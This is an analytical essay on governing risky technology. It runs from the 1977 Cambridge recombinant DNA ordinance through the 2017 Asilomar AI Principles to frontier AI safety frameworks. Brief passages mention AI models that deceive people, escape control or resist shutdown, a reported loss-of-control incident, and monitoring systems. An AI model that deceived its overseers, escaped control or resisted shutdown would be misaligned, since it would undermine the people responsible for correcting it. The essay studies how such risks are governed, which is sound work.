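The council passed the board's recommendations into law on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) records nine votes in favour. Mayor Vellucci sat on the nine-member council, so he must have voted for it, although Time's *Doomsday* reports that the councillors overrode him.

The most important provision required all recombinant DNA experiments in Cambridge, whoever funded them, to follow the NIH Guidelines, so the rules bound companies as well as universities. Anyone who broke them faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

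Other provisions went beyond what NIH required:

- Each institution's biohazards committee had to include a member of the technical staff and at least one outsider from the community.
- Institutions had to train all laboratory staff and write a manual of their procedures.
- They had to try to monitor whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
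- They had to test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Premises used for P2 and P3 work had to be effectively free of rodents and insects.

A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals, visit laboratories and set up a way for laboratory workers to report violations. The city also banned experiments more hazardous than those needing P3 and EK2. This ruled out both options NIH gave the biologist who wanted to clone genes from adult monkey tissue, so he would have had to leave Cambridge.

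Time called these standards "only slightly more strict" than NIH's, but David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the ordinance forbade research he wanted to do that was "legal by NIH" standards.

Some of the additions reflect who had taken part. In the spring of 1976 the MIT chapter of Science for the People had surveyed 150 technicians, students and others about conditions in their laboratories, and had drawn attention to poor training, a lack of clean places to eat and the absence of occupational health services. Asilomar's organisers had thought of laboratory workers mainly as people who might swallow the bacteria and carry them outside, whereas the Cambridge rules treated them as people who could fall ill themselves and might have something to report.

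Wider participation produced better questions about safety, gave more people a part in the decision and moved authority from a research funder to a health department. It did not bring weapons, commerce or human genetics back into the discussion. This record is the best evidence for the critics' claim, but it supports only part of it.

Some scientists wanted to discuss those subjects and found the emphasis on health frustrating. In Science for the People's *Recombinant DNA*, a bacterial geneticist at Harvard Medical School explained that his laboratory had decided not to use the technique, even though nobody could think of its planned experiments as health hazards. A review board limited to assessing hazards could not have considered his objection.

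Nobody ever did P3 work in the laboratory that started the dispute. By the time Harvard finished building it, NIH had relaxed the Guidelines and Ptashne could do his experiments in an ordinary room.

### Why companies came to like the rules

Many biologists in Cambridge felt that the ordinance hindered their work. Scheffler's study of the Boston area suggests that some companies, by contrast, found that strict local rules helped them operate, as long as the rules were settled.

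In 1980 Biogen, a company founded by an international group of scientists, was looking for an American site. An investor warned it about the Cambridge biohazards committee, but its scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Its finance director in Geneva saw another advantage in Cambridge. He wrote that the rules there were stricter than elsewhere but the battle had been fought, whereas "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities".

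Biogen even helped to restore the rules, which the city had accidentally repealed with another ordinance in 1978. The city's biohazards committee had nearly stopped functioning. The company worked with it on a new version, which also covered the large volumes of bacteria that manufacturers need. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It would not accept a full annual public review of its permit, because it did not want to spend millions of dollars on a building that the city might later prevent it from using. The council passed the revised ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against.

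Ptashne's company, the Genetics Institute, learned the same lesson by trying other cities first. It chose a building in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to a meeting, and one alderman asked how they were supposed to feel about something that had frightened the scientists themselves five years earlier. The company gave up and went to Boston, where residents near its site complained of "venture capital bandits" and the city wrote an ordinance. In 1982 it moved to Cambridge.

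Banks also cared about local rules. A biotechnology laboratory cost up to four times as much as an office and was hard to convert to other uses, so lenders worried that public opposition might delay or stop a project. Some asked the Cambridge committee for documents showing that a company had gone through the city's approval process. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had passed regulations on recombinant DNA, long after most scientists had stopped worrying about it.

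Scheffler argues convincingly that the rules did not drive the industry away, but it is harder to say how much they attracted it. Biogen and the Genetics Institute also wanted to be close to the two universities, and might have accepted almost any rules for that. In California, firms tended to choose towns that left them alone. Still, Berg's fear of public debate proved exaggerated in Cambridge, where the debate was loudest.

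Commerce had thus become a subject of public argument, which it had not been at Asilomar. But residents and officials mostly discussed what a company might put down the drain and what it would pay in tax. When Biogen wanted to expand in 1982, it promised jobs, and nobody came to the hearing to object. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company in the city. A city could do little about who should own the technique or who should profit from publicly funded research.

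The public's part in these decisions also shrank. In the early 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, offered towns a model ordinance based on the one in Cambridge. It left approvals to the local board of health instead of deciding them through public hearings. By then many of the activists had at last turned to the wider questions of cloning, human genetic manipulation and genetic screening, but they were largely absent from the local meetings where people made binding decisions.

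### Trade unions in Britain and a club in Europe

In 1976 the British government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. Its members included scientists, people from industry, trade union nominees and people chosen to represent the public interest. The group's main job was to examine proposed experiments and advise on the precautions each one needed.

The unions had a clear reason to take part, since technicians would be among the first to fall ill if something went wrong. Like the Cambridge board, the group brought affected people into decisions about containment. It also discussed commerce, but largely as a question of confidentiality, because companies did not want to reveal details of inventions they hoped to patent. It could discuss how to keep an applicant's secrets without deciding whether anyone should own the method. Because the group had dealt mostly with safety, it made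 sense that an advisory committee within the workplace safety system replaced it in 1984.

The leading molecular biologists of continental Europe and Britain took a different approach through EMBO, which had helped pay for European scientists to attend Asilomar. Cassata and de Chadarevian describe EMBO as a club of self-appointed elite scientists. In an unusual arrangement under a treaty that twelve countries signed in 1969, an intergovernmental body supplied public money, which EMBO, a private association, spent on fellowships, courses and workshops.

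EMBO's members worried about the Americans as well as about laboratory hazards. Charles Weissmann, a member of its council, told Weiner in May 1975 that a colleague had described the moratorium as a "closed shop". The colleague suspected that the Americans had got some interesting first results and were now discouraging everyone else from using the technique, while they would probably carry on themselves. Weissmann said that the idea was around, but did not say that he agreed with it.

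In January 1976 EMBO formed a standing committee on recombinant DNA. At its first meeting, held at Heathrow Airport in February, the committee proposed that Western Europe adopt the rules NIH was drafting. Shared rules would protect European laboratories from a competitive disadvantage. The committee also influenced the American rules, both when NIH was writing them and later when it was dismantling them. EMBO helped secure a high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg, which soon became obsolete as the rules relaxed.

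EMBO broadened participation only by adding more countries. Its participants were still molecular biologists, and the questions they added were about competition and access to laboratories. This fits the critics' expectation that specialists will attend to what their own field needs. But the British group and the Cambridge board had quite different members from EMBO, and all three spent most of their time on containment.

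### Back to Asilomar in 2025

The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, "The Spirit of Asilomar", tried to widen both the membership and the agenda. The meeting was held at the same conference centre in February 2025, and its 300 or so participants were a larger and more varied group than in 1975. One of the five themes covered dangerous pathogen research and biological weapons, which Baltimore had excluded in 1975. Another covered the use of AI in biotechnology.

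This makes it a useful comparison with Cambridge, where a broad membership had a narrow remit. Once the organisers had put weapons on the programme, participants could discuss them without first having to argue that the subject belonged there, as the plasmid group had in 1975.

Participants at the meeting published 27 "entreaties", requests and recommendations on separate subjects, rather than an equivalent of the Summary Statement. An entreaty needed the support of only 10 per cent of the participants, or about 30 people, which protected minority views. Under a similar rule in 1975, Novick's group could probably have published its call for a treaty.

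The disadvantage is that publication alone does not show that the participants agreed. Some entreaties may have had overwhelming support, but the rule did not require it, and two of them could in principle contradict each other. NIH had a single set of proposals to adopt in 1975, whereas a government official who wanted to act on the entreaties in 2025 would first have had to choose among them.

Cobb noticed that human genetic engineering was still missing from the debates. Participants could hardly have thought the subject remote after He Jiankui's experiment, and they were not all molecular biologists, so a narrow guest list doesn't explain the omission.

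### Who sets the terms

In all these cases, the terms of reference influenced which subjects people discussed more than the membership did. The specialists in the plasmid group could raise weapons because their instructions did not limit biohazards to accidents. A nurse, a nun and a social worker in Cambridge had a narrower instruction and stayed within it. The organisers of Asilomar still dropped the specialists' proposal, so it also matters who can overrule a group that reads its instructions broadly.

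Membership affected how a group handled a subject more than which subjects it considered. The Cambridge board asked who would check on the laboratories and who would look after the technicians, and it was willing to ban experiments that NIH allowed. A group of Harvard and MIT biologists would probably not have recommended such a ban.

One could reply that a truly independent public would have written its own terms of reference. Vellucci and the council came close to this, since nobody made them define the issue as one of health. They had a good reason to define it that way, because the city's health powers let it fine a laboratory or shut it down. If they had asked the board to judge the ethics of human genetic engineering, the report might have been more interesting, but the city could not have enforced much of it.

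Those powers could occasionally affect a wider issue indirectly. In the mid-1980s, Cambridge prohibited a local consulting firm from moving or storing the toxic chemicals it was studying for the Department of Defense. The firm sued, but the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the ban, so the city obstructed military research without taking a position on whether the military should be doing it.

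The trade-off between discussing many subjects and reaching decisions is real, but it depends on what a body has the power to do. A city could decide about laboratories, while 300 people at a conference could discuss almost anything. Decisions about weapons needed governments that could negotiate and inspect, and decisions about patents needed legislators, courts and universities. Adding citizens to the Asilomar conference would have made its decisions about containment fairer and perhaps more careful, but the critics would also have needed to take the other subjects to institutions with the power to decide them.

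## The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles as a revival

The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in January 2017 discussed subjects much like the ones Berg and Baltimore had excluded from the 1975 conference. The 23 Asilomar AI Principles they agreed on cover weapons, the sharing of wealth and the future of humanity. But the participants wrote no rule that a laboratory could follow, and no institution was prepared to enforce one.

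The organisers never quite said that they meant to repeat the biologists' conference, though the place and the name suggest it. The clearest statements about the parallel come from an earlier and much smaller meeting.

### Why Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. Most of its members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. The group photograph in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* shows 19 people.

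Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) explained that they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked the symbolism, since they shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to write a report as crisp and readable as the one from 1975. "However, the symbolism stops there," they added. The biologists had met during a moratorium because their field was moving so fast, whereas AI researchers openly found their own field's pace a little disappointing.

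AAAI had asked the panel to consider whether guidelines for AI research would be worth writing, but the interim report contains none. The panel as a whole doubted that computers would start an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. One subgroup wanted to tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were and to concentrate on nearer-term problems. Other members discussed privacy, criminal software and liability for a machine's mistakes. Like the biologists in 1975, who had focused on the accident people feared most, the panel preferred problems its members could act on, but in 2009 this meant setting that kind of fear aside.

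The panel led to a regular forum for the remaining questions, which Asilomar's organisers had not planned in 1975. Horvitz (2014) wrote in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that many of these questions would be hard to address in a single setting. He persuaded Stanford University to host a hundred-year programme, with a new study every five years. His list of topics included warfare, threats to democracy and the effects of automation on work. The programme can study these topics and make recommendations, but it cannot enforce them.

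About five years after the 2009 meeting, many AI researchers had become more worried. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman attributed this mainly to machines finally learning to see and hear. He described the 2009 meeting as "modeled after" the one in 1975, but he did not think the biologists' solution would work for AI. Their experiments had posed an immediate risk that physical containment had largely dealt with. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, because driverless cars and trading systems needed it too. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on what a system can do or a second system that monitors the first.

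The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, then took the lead. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and others had founded it in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. According to the encyclopedia article *Future of Life Institute*, its first conference, in Puerto Rico in 2015, aimed to identify research that could increase the benefits of AI. Two open letters followed, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons. Tens of thousands of people signed or supported them, according to the institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

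The institute held its second conference at Asilomar. In the announcement, Ariel Conn of the institute called it a "sequel" to its Puerto Rico conference (Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*). Neither she nor her colleagues mentioned the 1975 conference in the announcement, the newsletter or their account of how they drafted the principles.

The organisers of the 2017 meeting can hardly have missed the connection to 1975. Horvitz and Selman both sat on the scientific organising committee. No one from the original conference did, but Katja Grace attended, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) had presented her study of 1975 as a source of possible lessons for AI. Martin Rees, who had once explained why such voluntary agreements had become harder to reach, spoke on the policy panel. The symbolism was deliberate in 2009 and probably conscious in 2017, but the 2017 organisers did not publicly argue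 that the biologists' method suited AI.

### From a long list to 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers read reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage it. They looked for overlaps, simplified where they could, and turned the list into a draft set of principles. Before the conference they surveyed attendees for improvements and additions, and revised the draft substantially.

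At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised principles. They improved some, proposed several new ones, and sometimes produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

The 2017 procedure was fairer than Berg's hurried vote on the whole statement in 1975. Participants could support some principles and reject others, and they had been able to comment on a draft before they arrived.

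However, the threshold meant that if about 157 people answered the survey, any 16 of them could keep a principle out by withholding support. The 2017 rule therefore favoured wording that hardly anyone would object to, whereas the biologists' 10 per cent rule in 2025 let minorities publish specific demands. The organisers' account does not list the versions that failed, so outsiders cannot tell which disagreements the threshold removed.

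Researchers who disagreed about the dangers of AI could still sign the same principles. Principle 19 states that, "there being no consensus," people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed but told the Future of Life Institute that this principle bothered him. He thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, and he was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. Another signatory, Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, supported the principle. He compared it to cryptography, where researchers assume the worst case, and said people should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible.

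### What the principles cover

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups them under research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Sorting them by subject makes it easier to compare them with the agenda of 1975:

| Subject | Principles |
|---|---|
| How researchers and funders should behave | 1 to 5 |
| Making systems reliable and finding out why they fail | 6, 7 and 10 |
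| Courts, responsibility, human rights and privacy | 8, 9, 11, 12 and 13 |
| Who benefits from AI, and who controls it | 14 to 17, and 23 |
| Autonomous weapons | 18 |
| Planning for much more capable AI | 19 to 22 |

Only the second row and part of the last resemble the laboratory hazards that dominated the 1975 conference. Principle 15 calls for broad sharing of the prosperity that AI creates. Under principle 16, humans should choose whether and how to hand decisions to AI systems. Principle 17 concerns the political power that highly advanced AI would give whoever controls it, a subject with no real counterpart in the Summary Statement. Principle 18 reads, in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided."

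The 2017 meeting did not narrow its topics as the 1975 conference had. Baltimore had ruled out discussion of weapons in his opening speech in 1975, but the AI group included them. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who campaigned against autonomous weapons, said he had joined the discussions partly because an arms race in such weapons was already happening.

Principle 18 opposes an arms race in autonomous weapons but not the weapons themselves, and it does not call for a treaty, whereas Novick's plasmid group had called for one. Some companies whose leaders attended have since taken on military work. Principles 14 and 15 cover the benefits of AI but not who should own it, much as the 1975 conference left out Stanford's patent. Most of the principles also do not identify who has to act. Principle 15, for example, leaves open whether companies, governments or somebody else should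 share the benefits. One exception is principle 5, under which teams developing AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety.

### The guests and the sponsors

Published attendance figures differ. Conn's list of participants has 157 entries, including one unidentified person from the group photograph. It omits at least two speakers, so the true number was slightly higher. The 1975 meeting was, by coincidence, almost exactly the same size. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), the fullest critique of the principles, gives a figure of more than 1,000 participants, which may actually be the number of people who signed the principles afterwards.

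The group was more varied than the biologists of 1975 and included economists, philosophers, lawyers, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch sat on the policy panel, whereas the 1975 conference had no representatives from public-interest organisations. Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft Research, discussed law with Google's general counsel and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

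Companies were also much more prominent than in 1975. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) includes Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark attended from OpenAI, which they later left to help found Anthropic. Two panels discussed what automation would do to work and the economy. All nine panellists came from universities or technology companies, and none from a trade union.

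Public money had paid for the biologists' conference. Conn thanks a research centre, the Open Philanthropy Project and three wealthy individuals for sponsoring the AI meeting: Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, and Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI with Altman.

The organisers' preparation probably contributed more to the breadth of the principles than the guest list did. They had collected a wide range of opinions before anyone arrived, so participants who cared about weapons or inequality did not need to argue for including those subjects. By contrast, the Cambridge review board had a varied membership but a narrow task.

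### No containment levels and no funder

Principle 22 of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that could improve themselves, but does not describe any. The 1976 NIH Guidelines, by contrast, specified the containment each experiment needed.

Principle 21 is the closest to the biologists' method. Under it, efforts to reduce the risks of AI should be "commensurate with their expected impact", much as containment was supposed to match the estimated risk under the Summary Statement. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who signed the principles, thought that a great deal depended on the word "commensurate". In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he illustrated why with a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but had a probability of only 0.000001 per cent.

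That is one chance in 100 million. If the catastrophe killed everyone, and about 7.5 billion people were alive, multiplying the probability by the damage would give an expected loss of 75 lives, comparable to a serious train crash. Someone who considered only the probability would ignore the risk, while someone who considered only the damage would spend almost anything to prevent it. But including a trillion people who might live in the future adds about 10,000 lives to the expected loss. Lin worried that very large numbers would always dominate the calculation.

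The biologists had no reliable probabilities either, but they still set specific precautions for each class of experiment. The business news site Quartz drew the same contrast, arguing that the AI conference "only has principles" and that the industry needed to agree on which kinds of research were hazardous and how to limit them.

This would have been difficult in 2017. Selman had pointed out that dangerous and harmless systems share the same technology. Researchers also disagreed about whether the worst dangers existed, and some of those dangers involved machines nobody had built. Still, the organisers could have tried to match precautions to the systems people were already using. Principle 8 shows what this might look like. Under it, when an autonomous system takes part in a judicial decision, a competent human authority should be able to check the system's explanation.

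Enforcement was weaker still. NIH could make containment a condition of its grants, whereas the Future of Life Institute offered its principles as "aspirational goals" and invited people to sign them. More than 5,700 people have signed, but signing does not expose them to inspections or the loss of a grant. Many leading AI laboratories belonged to companies that funded their own research, so even a determined public funder would have had little leverage over them.

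Lin also saw that codes of ethics would be harder to impose on AI researchers than on doctors and lawyers, whose professions require training and a licence. Anyone who can write code can work on AI, so it is hard to say who belongs to the profession, let alone discipline its members. He thought principles were much better than nothing, but said "we're going to be in for a rough ride" if they were the main line of defence.

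### Blue and Hogan's three charges

Gwendolyn Blue of the University of Calgary and Mél Hogan of Queen's University in Ontario accuse the institute of using Asilomar's prestige to promote longtermism, limit public engagement and strengthen industry's control over the rules for AI.

Longtermism is the view that protecting people who may live in the distant future should be a priority now. Blue and Hogan see it in the opening statement of the principles, which promises benefits "in the decades and centuries ahead", and in the principles' attention to superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. They argue that speculation about doomsday draws attention away from harm that automated systems already cause, such as intrusive surveillance and racial discrimination, and from the companies responsible.

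They are right that some important harms are missing. None of the 23 principles mentions racial or sexual discrimination. The closest is principle 11, which refers generally to human dignity and rights. The omission is easy to overlook. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's unfinished encyclopedia entry, *Asilomar AI Principles*, says the principles aim to avoid "unfair bias", but that aim is not in the text it reprints.

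But the charge does not fit the document as a whole. Only five principles are listed under longer-term issues, and those on privacy, courts and unexplained failures apply to systems already in use in 2017. Several signatories also rejected the idea that one must choose between addressing present and future harm. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of modern AI, said that sharing the benefits was "very central to the safety question", because people in an unequal and violent world are more likely to misuse the technology.

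On public engagement, Blue and Hogan object that only invited guests could shape the agenda. Anyone could sign the principles later, but by then the text was settled. They list prominent critics of the industry who were absent, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini. The list wrongly includes Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, who appears in both the group photograph and the booklet of participants. With Whittaker, Crawford and the civil-liberties groups there, the meeting was less uniform than Blue and Hogan suggest, but this does not answer their main point that the people AI affects had no part in choosing the questions.

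Blue and Hogan quote the institute's defence that meetings of experts from industry and academia "can significantly improve common understanding". Lin argued that people who create a technology share responsibility for its effects and cannot leave it to lawyers and ethicists. He also valued the principles as a "meta-analysis" that combined earlier proposals from several bodies. These are good reasons for researchers to meet, but they do not show that the meeting's conclusions should carry more authority than those of other people. Lin himself said that AI safety was partly a matter of policy and social norms.

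The charge about industry is the best supported. Berg had warned that it would be too late for this kind of agreement once corporate scientists dominated a field, and Blue and Hogan apply his warning to AI. At least four of the organising committee's seven members worked mainly at universities, but Horvitz was at Microsoft and Peter Norvig at Google, and some of the people who paid for the meeting or spoke at it had a financial stake in the technology. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, took part, and in a notice by CSER (2017) its director praised "such strong leadership from the AI community", which is the leadership Blue and Hogan object to.

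They exaggerate in saying that much of the conference was about how to circumvent regulation. The published question for the session on law was how to make legal systems and treaties fairer and keep them up to date with AI, and one speaker, Matt Scherer, discussed how public bodies could manage its risks. It would be more accurate to say that the principles leave regulation out. Principle 3 is that there should be "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers, and none of the 23 contains a proposal for a particular law.

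Blue and Hogan's comparison with 1975 combines two different complaints. They fault the biologists for keeping to laboratory hazards that experts understood, and the AI group for turning to dangers that nobody yet understood. The subjects neglected in 1975, such as human cloning, were mostly more speculative than the ones on the agenda, while those neglected in 2017 were, on their account, the familiar ones. An organiser who tried to avoid the first mistake by looking further ahead would risk making the second. The complaints are compatible if the real objection is that developers choose which dangers count, but that objection would apply even if the developers chose well.

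Loss of control has also become a less speculative danger. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman's panel wanted to reassure the public that large-scale loss of control was unlikely. By August 2026 the Future of Life Institute was reporting "a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI" in its newsletter. A single incident does not prove the panel wrong, but it makes the whole subject harder to dismiss as a distraction.

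### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months and to use the time to develop safety protocols with outside experts. The letter cited the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar AI Principles and quoted principle 20, which says that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with appropriate care and resources. It used the principles as a standard and said that the industry was not meeting it.

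The pause proposed in 2023 resembled the 1974 moratorium, but the institute called for it six years after its conference, whereas the moratorium came before the 1975 conference. Some signers of the 1974 letter were also limiting their own work, while the 2023 letter depended on competing companies giving up a possible advantage at the same time. About 32,000 people eventually signed it, but the leading developers went on to train much more powerful models.

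Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied almost at once. They had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and Google had dismissed Gebru and Mitchell from its AI ethics team. According to Blue and Hogan, the four critics' statement condemned the letter as misleading and fear-mongering. On this view, phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what the systems can do and make them sound like independent agents, so people stop asking what the companies behind them are responsible for. Blue and Hogan also dislike the hope expressed in the letter that a pause would "give society a chance to adapt", because it leaves the public to adjust to developers' decisions.

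This criticism of the wording is fair, but it does not settle whether a pause was a good idea. Someone who thinks companies are causing harm now could also want them to stop building larger models for six months. The two sides disagreed about why developers should be held back and whether developers should write the rules that followed.

Tegmark later said that one aim of the letter had been to start a public conversation about existential risk, whereas Berg had feared a public debate. In October 2023 the institute joined Encode Justice in a letter calling for three US policies meant to address both present and future harms. That letter answered part of the criticism, and it appealed to government instead of asking laboratories to restrain themselves.

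### Later appeals to Asilomar

More recent campaigns to slow AI rely much less on the Asilomar name. In September 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 106,000 people have signed it. The demand does not refer to either Asilomar meeting, and the requirement for public buy-in gives the public a role that neither meeting did. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow development. The institute's one-line newsletter announcement of this did not appeal to 1975 or 2017, but that is weak evidence about the employees' own reasons.

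Critics now seem at least as likely as campaigners to mention the precedent. Inf'OGM, a French publication sceptical of genetic engineering, linked the biologists' closed meetings in 1975 and 2025 to the 2017 AI conference and pointed out that Musk had signed the principles.

The institute has taken some of the principles to bodies that can act on them. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons to begin that November. Their proposal goes well beyond principle 18 and is close to what Novick's group had wanted for biological weapons. In February 2026, after the US Department of War issued an ultimatum in a dispute over limits on AI, Tegmark called on legislators to write those limits into law. He said people's safety and rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

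## The case that AI developers' threat models repeat the narrowing

Many of the rules AI developers follow on the most serious dangers are internal policies of the kind Tegmark complained about. Since 2023 the leading companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which tie dangerous capabilities of their most advanced models to tests and safeguards. The frameworks resemble NIH's 1976 Guidelines much more than the 2017 principles do. A developer names a hazard, decides how much of it is acceptable, tests for it and takes precautions. Critics object that this method suits some hazards far better than others, and that the companies have built their idea of safety around those.

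### From scenario to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company chooses which risks to study. Staff begin with a threat model, a scenario in which someone uses an AI model to cause severe harm or the model causes it by itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff then set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the scenario becomes a serious possibility. They evaluate each new model against the threshold, and if a model crosses it, the company has to put safeguards in place.

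OpenAI uses two thresholds for each hazard. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase a danger that already exists, and OpenAI will not release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the "Critical" level would create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, reviews the test results and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a committee of the board, accept or reject the recommendations.

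The procedure can work quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Staff had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached their conclusion the night before.

Google DeepMind follows much the same steps under other names. It calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier risk, explains these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer does more to prevent it. According to the contents of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff identify a risk, assess it before any precautions, reduce it, assess the remaining risk, and decide whether to accept it.

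The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic describes what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry alone, arguing that the world might become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued with weak protections.

The three companies' lists overlap a good deal:

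| Hazard | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | Tracked | Covered |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No separate threshold | Under research | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Tracked | Covered |
| AI that automates AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Covered |
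| Models that deceive people or escape control | Threshold | Under research | Covered |
| Manipulation of people's beliefs | No separate threshold | Removed in 2025 | Covered |

None of the lists includes job losses, discrimination or surveillance. They also omit weapons that a government builds or aims using a model it bought lawfully, unless those weapons fall into one of the categories above.

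### What Anthropic took from the laboratory

*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a 2024 announcement, describes the company's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as "Inspired by Biosafety Levels", the graded scale of laboratory containment that resembles NIH's P1 to P4. ASL-1 was for systems with very basic abilities, such as a chess program, and each higher level required stricter precautions.

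The first version, from September 2023, stayed close to the original. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic set out capability levels with the precautions each would require, and committed to pause if it could not have the precautions ready in time. At first "ASL" referred to both models and safeguards, somewhat as if a germ and the room containing it shared one number. In October 2024 Anthropic limited the term to safeguards.

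The February 2026 rewrite kept less of the scheme. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe the protections on its existing models. ASL-3, for example, includes programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and security measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For more capable future models, it dropped the fixed lists of controls as "overly rigid". It now thinks a developer should make a strong argument that the risk is low, by whatever means.

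The principle of matching precautions to danger thus survived without the table of precautions. Genetic engineering had moved in the opposite direction, from the rough levels of Asilomar to NIH's detailed chart. A biologist in 1976 could look up the containment she needed, but a developer whose model reaches one of Anthropic's higher thresholds has to make a persuasive case to others. Anthropic concedes that people may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

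The change was sensible because nobody can yet specify the right controls for machines that do not exist. But outsiders can check a fixed list more easily, the way a safety officer in 1976 could see whether a laboratory had an air lock.

In biosafety, danger also means something harmful escaping from the custody of responsible people. Much of Anthropic's policy fits this picture, since it guards against thieves who might copy the weights and strangers who might trick the model into helping them. The policy goes further at its highest threshold, where Anthropic wants controls strong enough to restrain a company's own staff, including its chief executive. But no containment rule restrains an institution that is entitled to have the organism and intends to use it. Novick's plasmid group asked for a treaty in 1975 because an army was such an institution.

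### Additions and removals

The lists have changed often, and not always in the same direction. OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, the danger that models might become very good at changing people's minds, until the company removed it in April 2025. The company said that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

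Five months later Google DeepMind added almost the same hazard to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes its definition of "harmful manipulation", which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had developed a new set of evaluations for it. Two leading laboratories had reached opposite conclusions in the same year about whether the danger belonged in a framework, which suggests that whether a hazard counts as testable depends partly on whether a company decides to build the test.

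OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower tier in 2025, saying that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting and citing the physical difficulty of obtaining the materials. So a hazard that could plainly kill thousands of people received less demanding treatment, partly because OpenAI could not measure it properly. The company said it would consult American officials and put nuclear risks ahead of radiological ones in its research, because the nuclear risks were probably much more severe.

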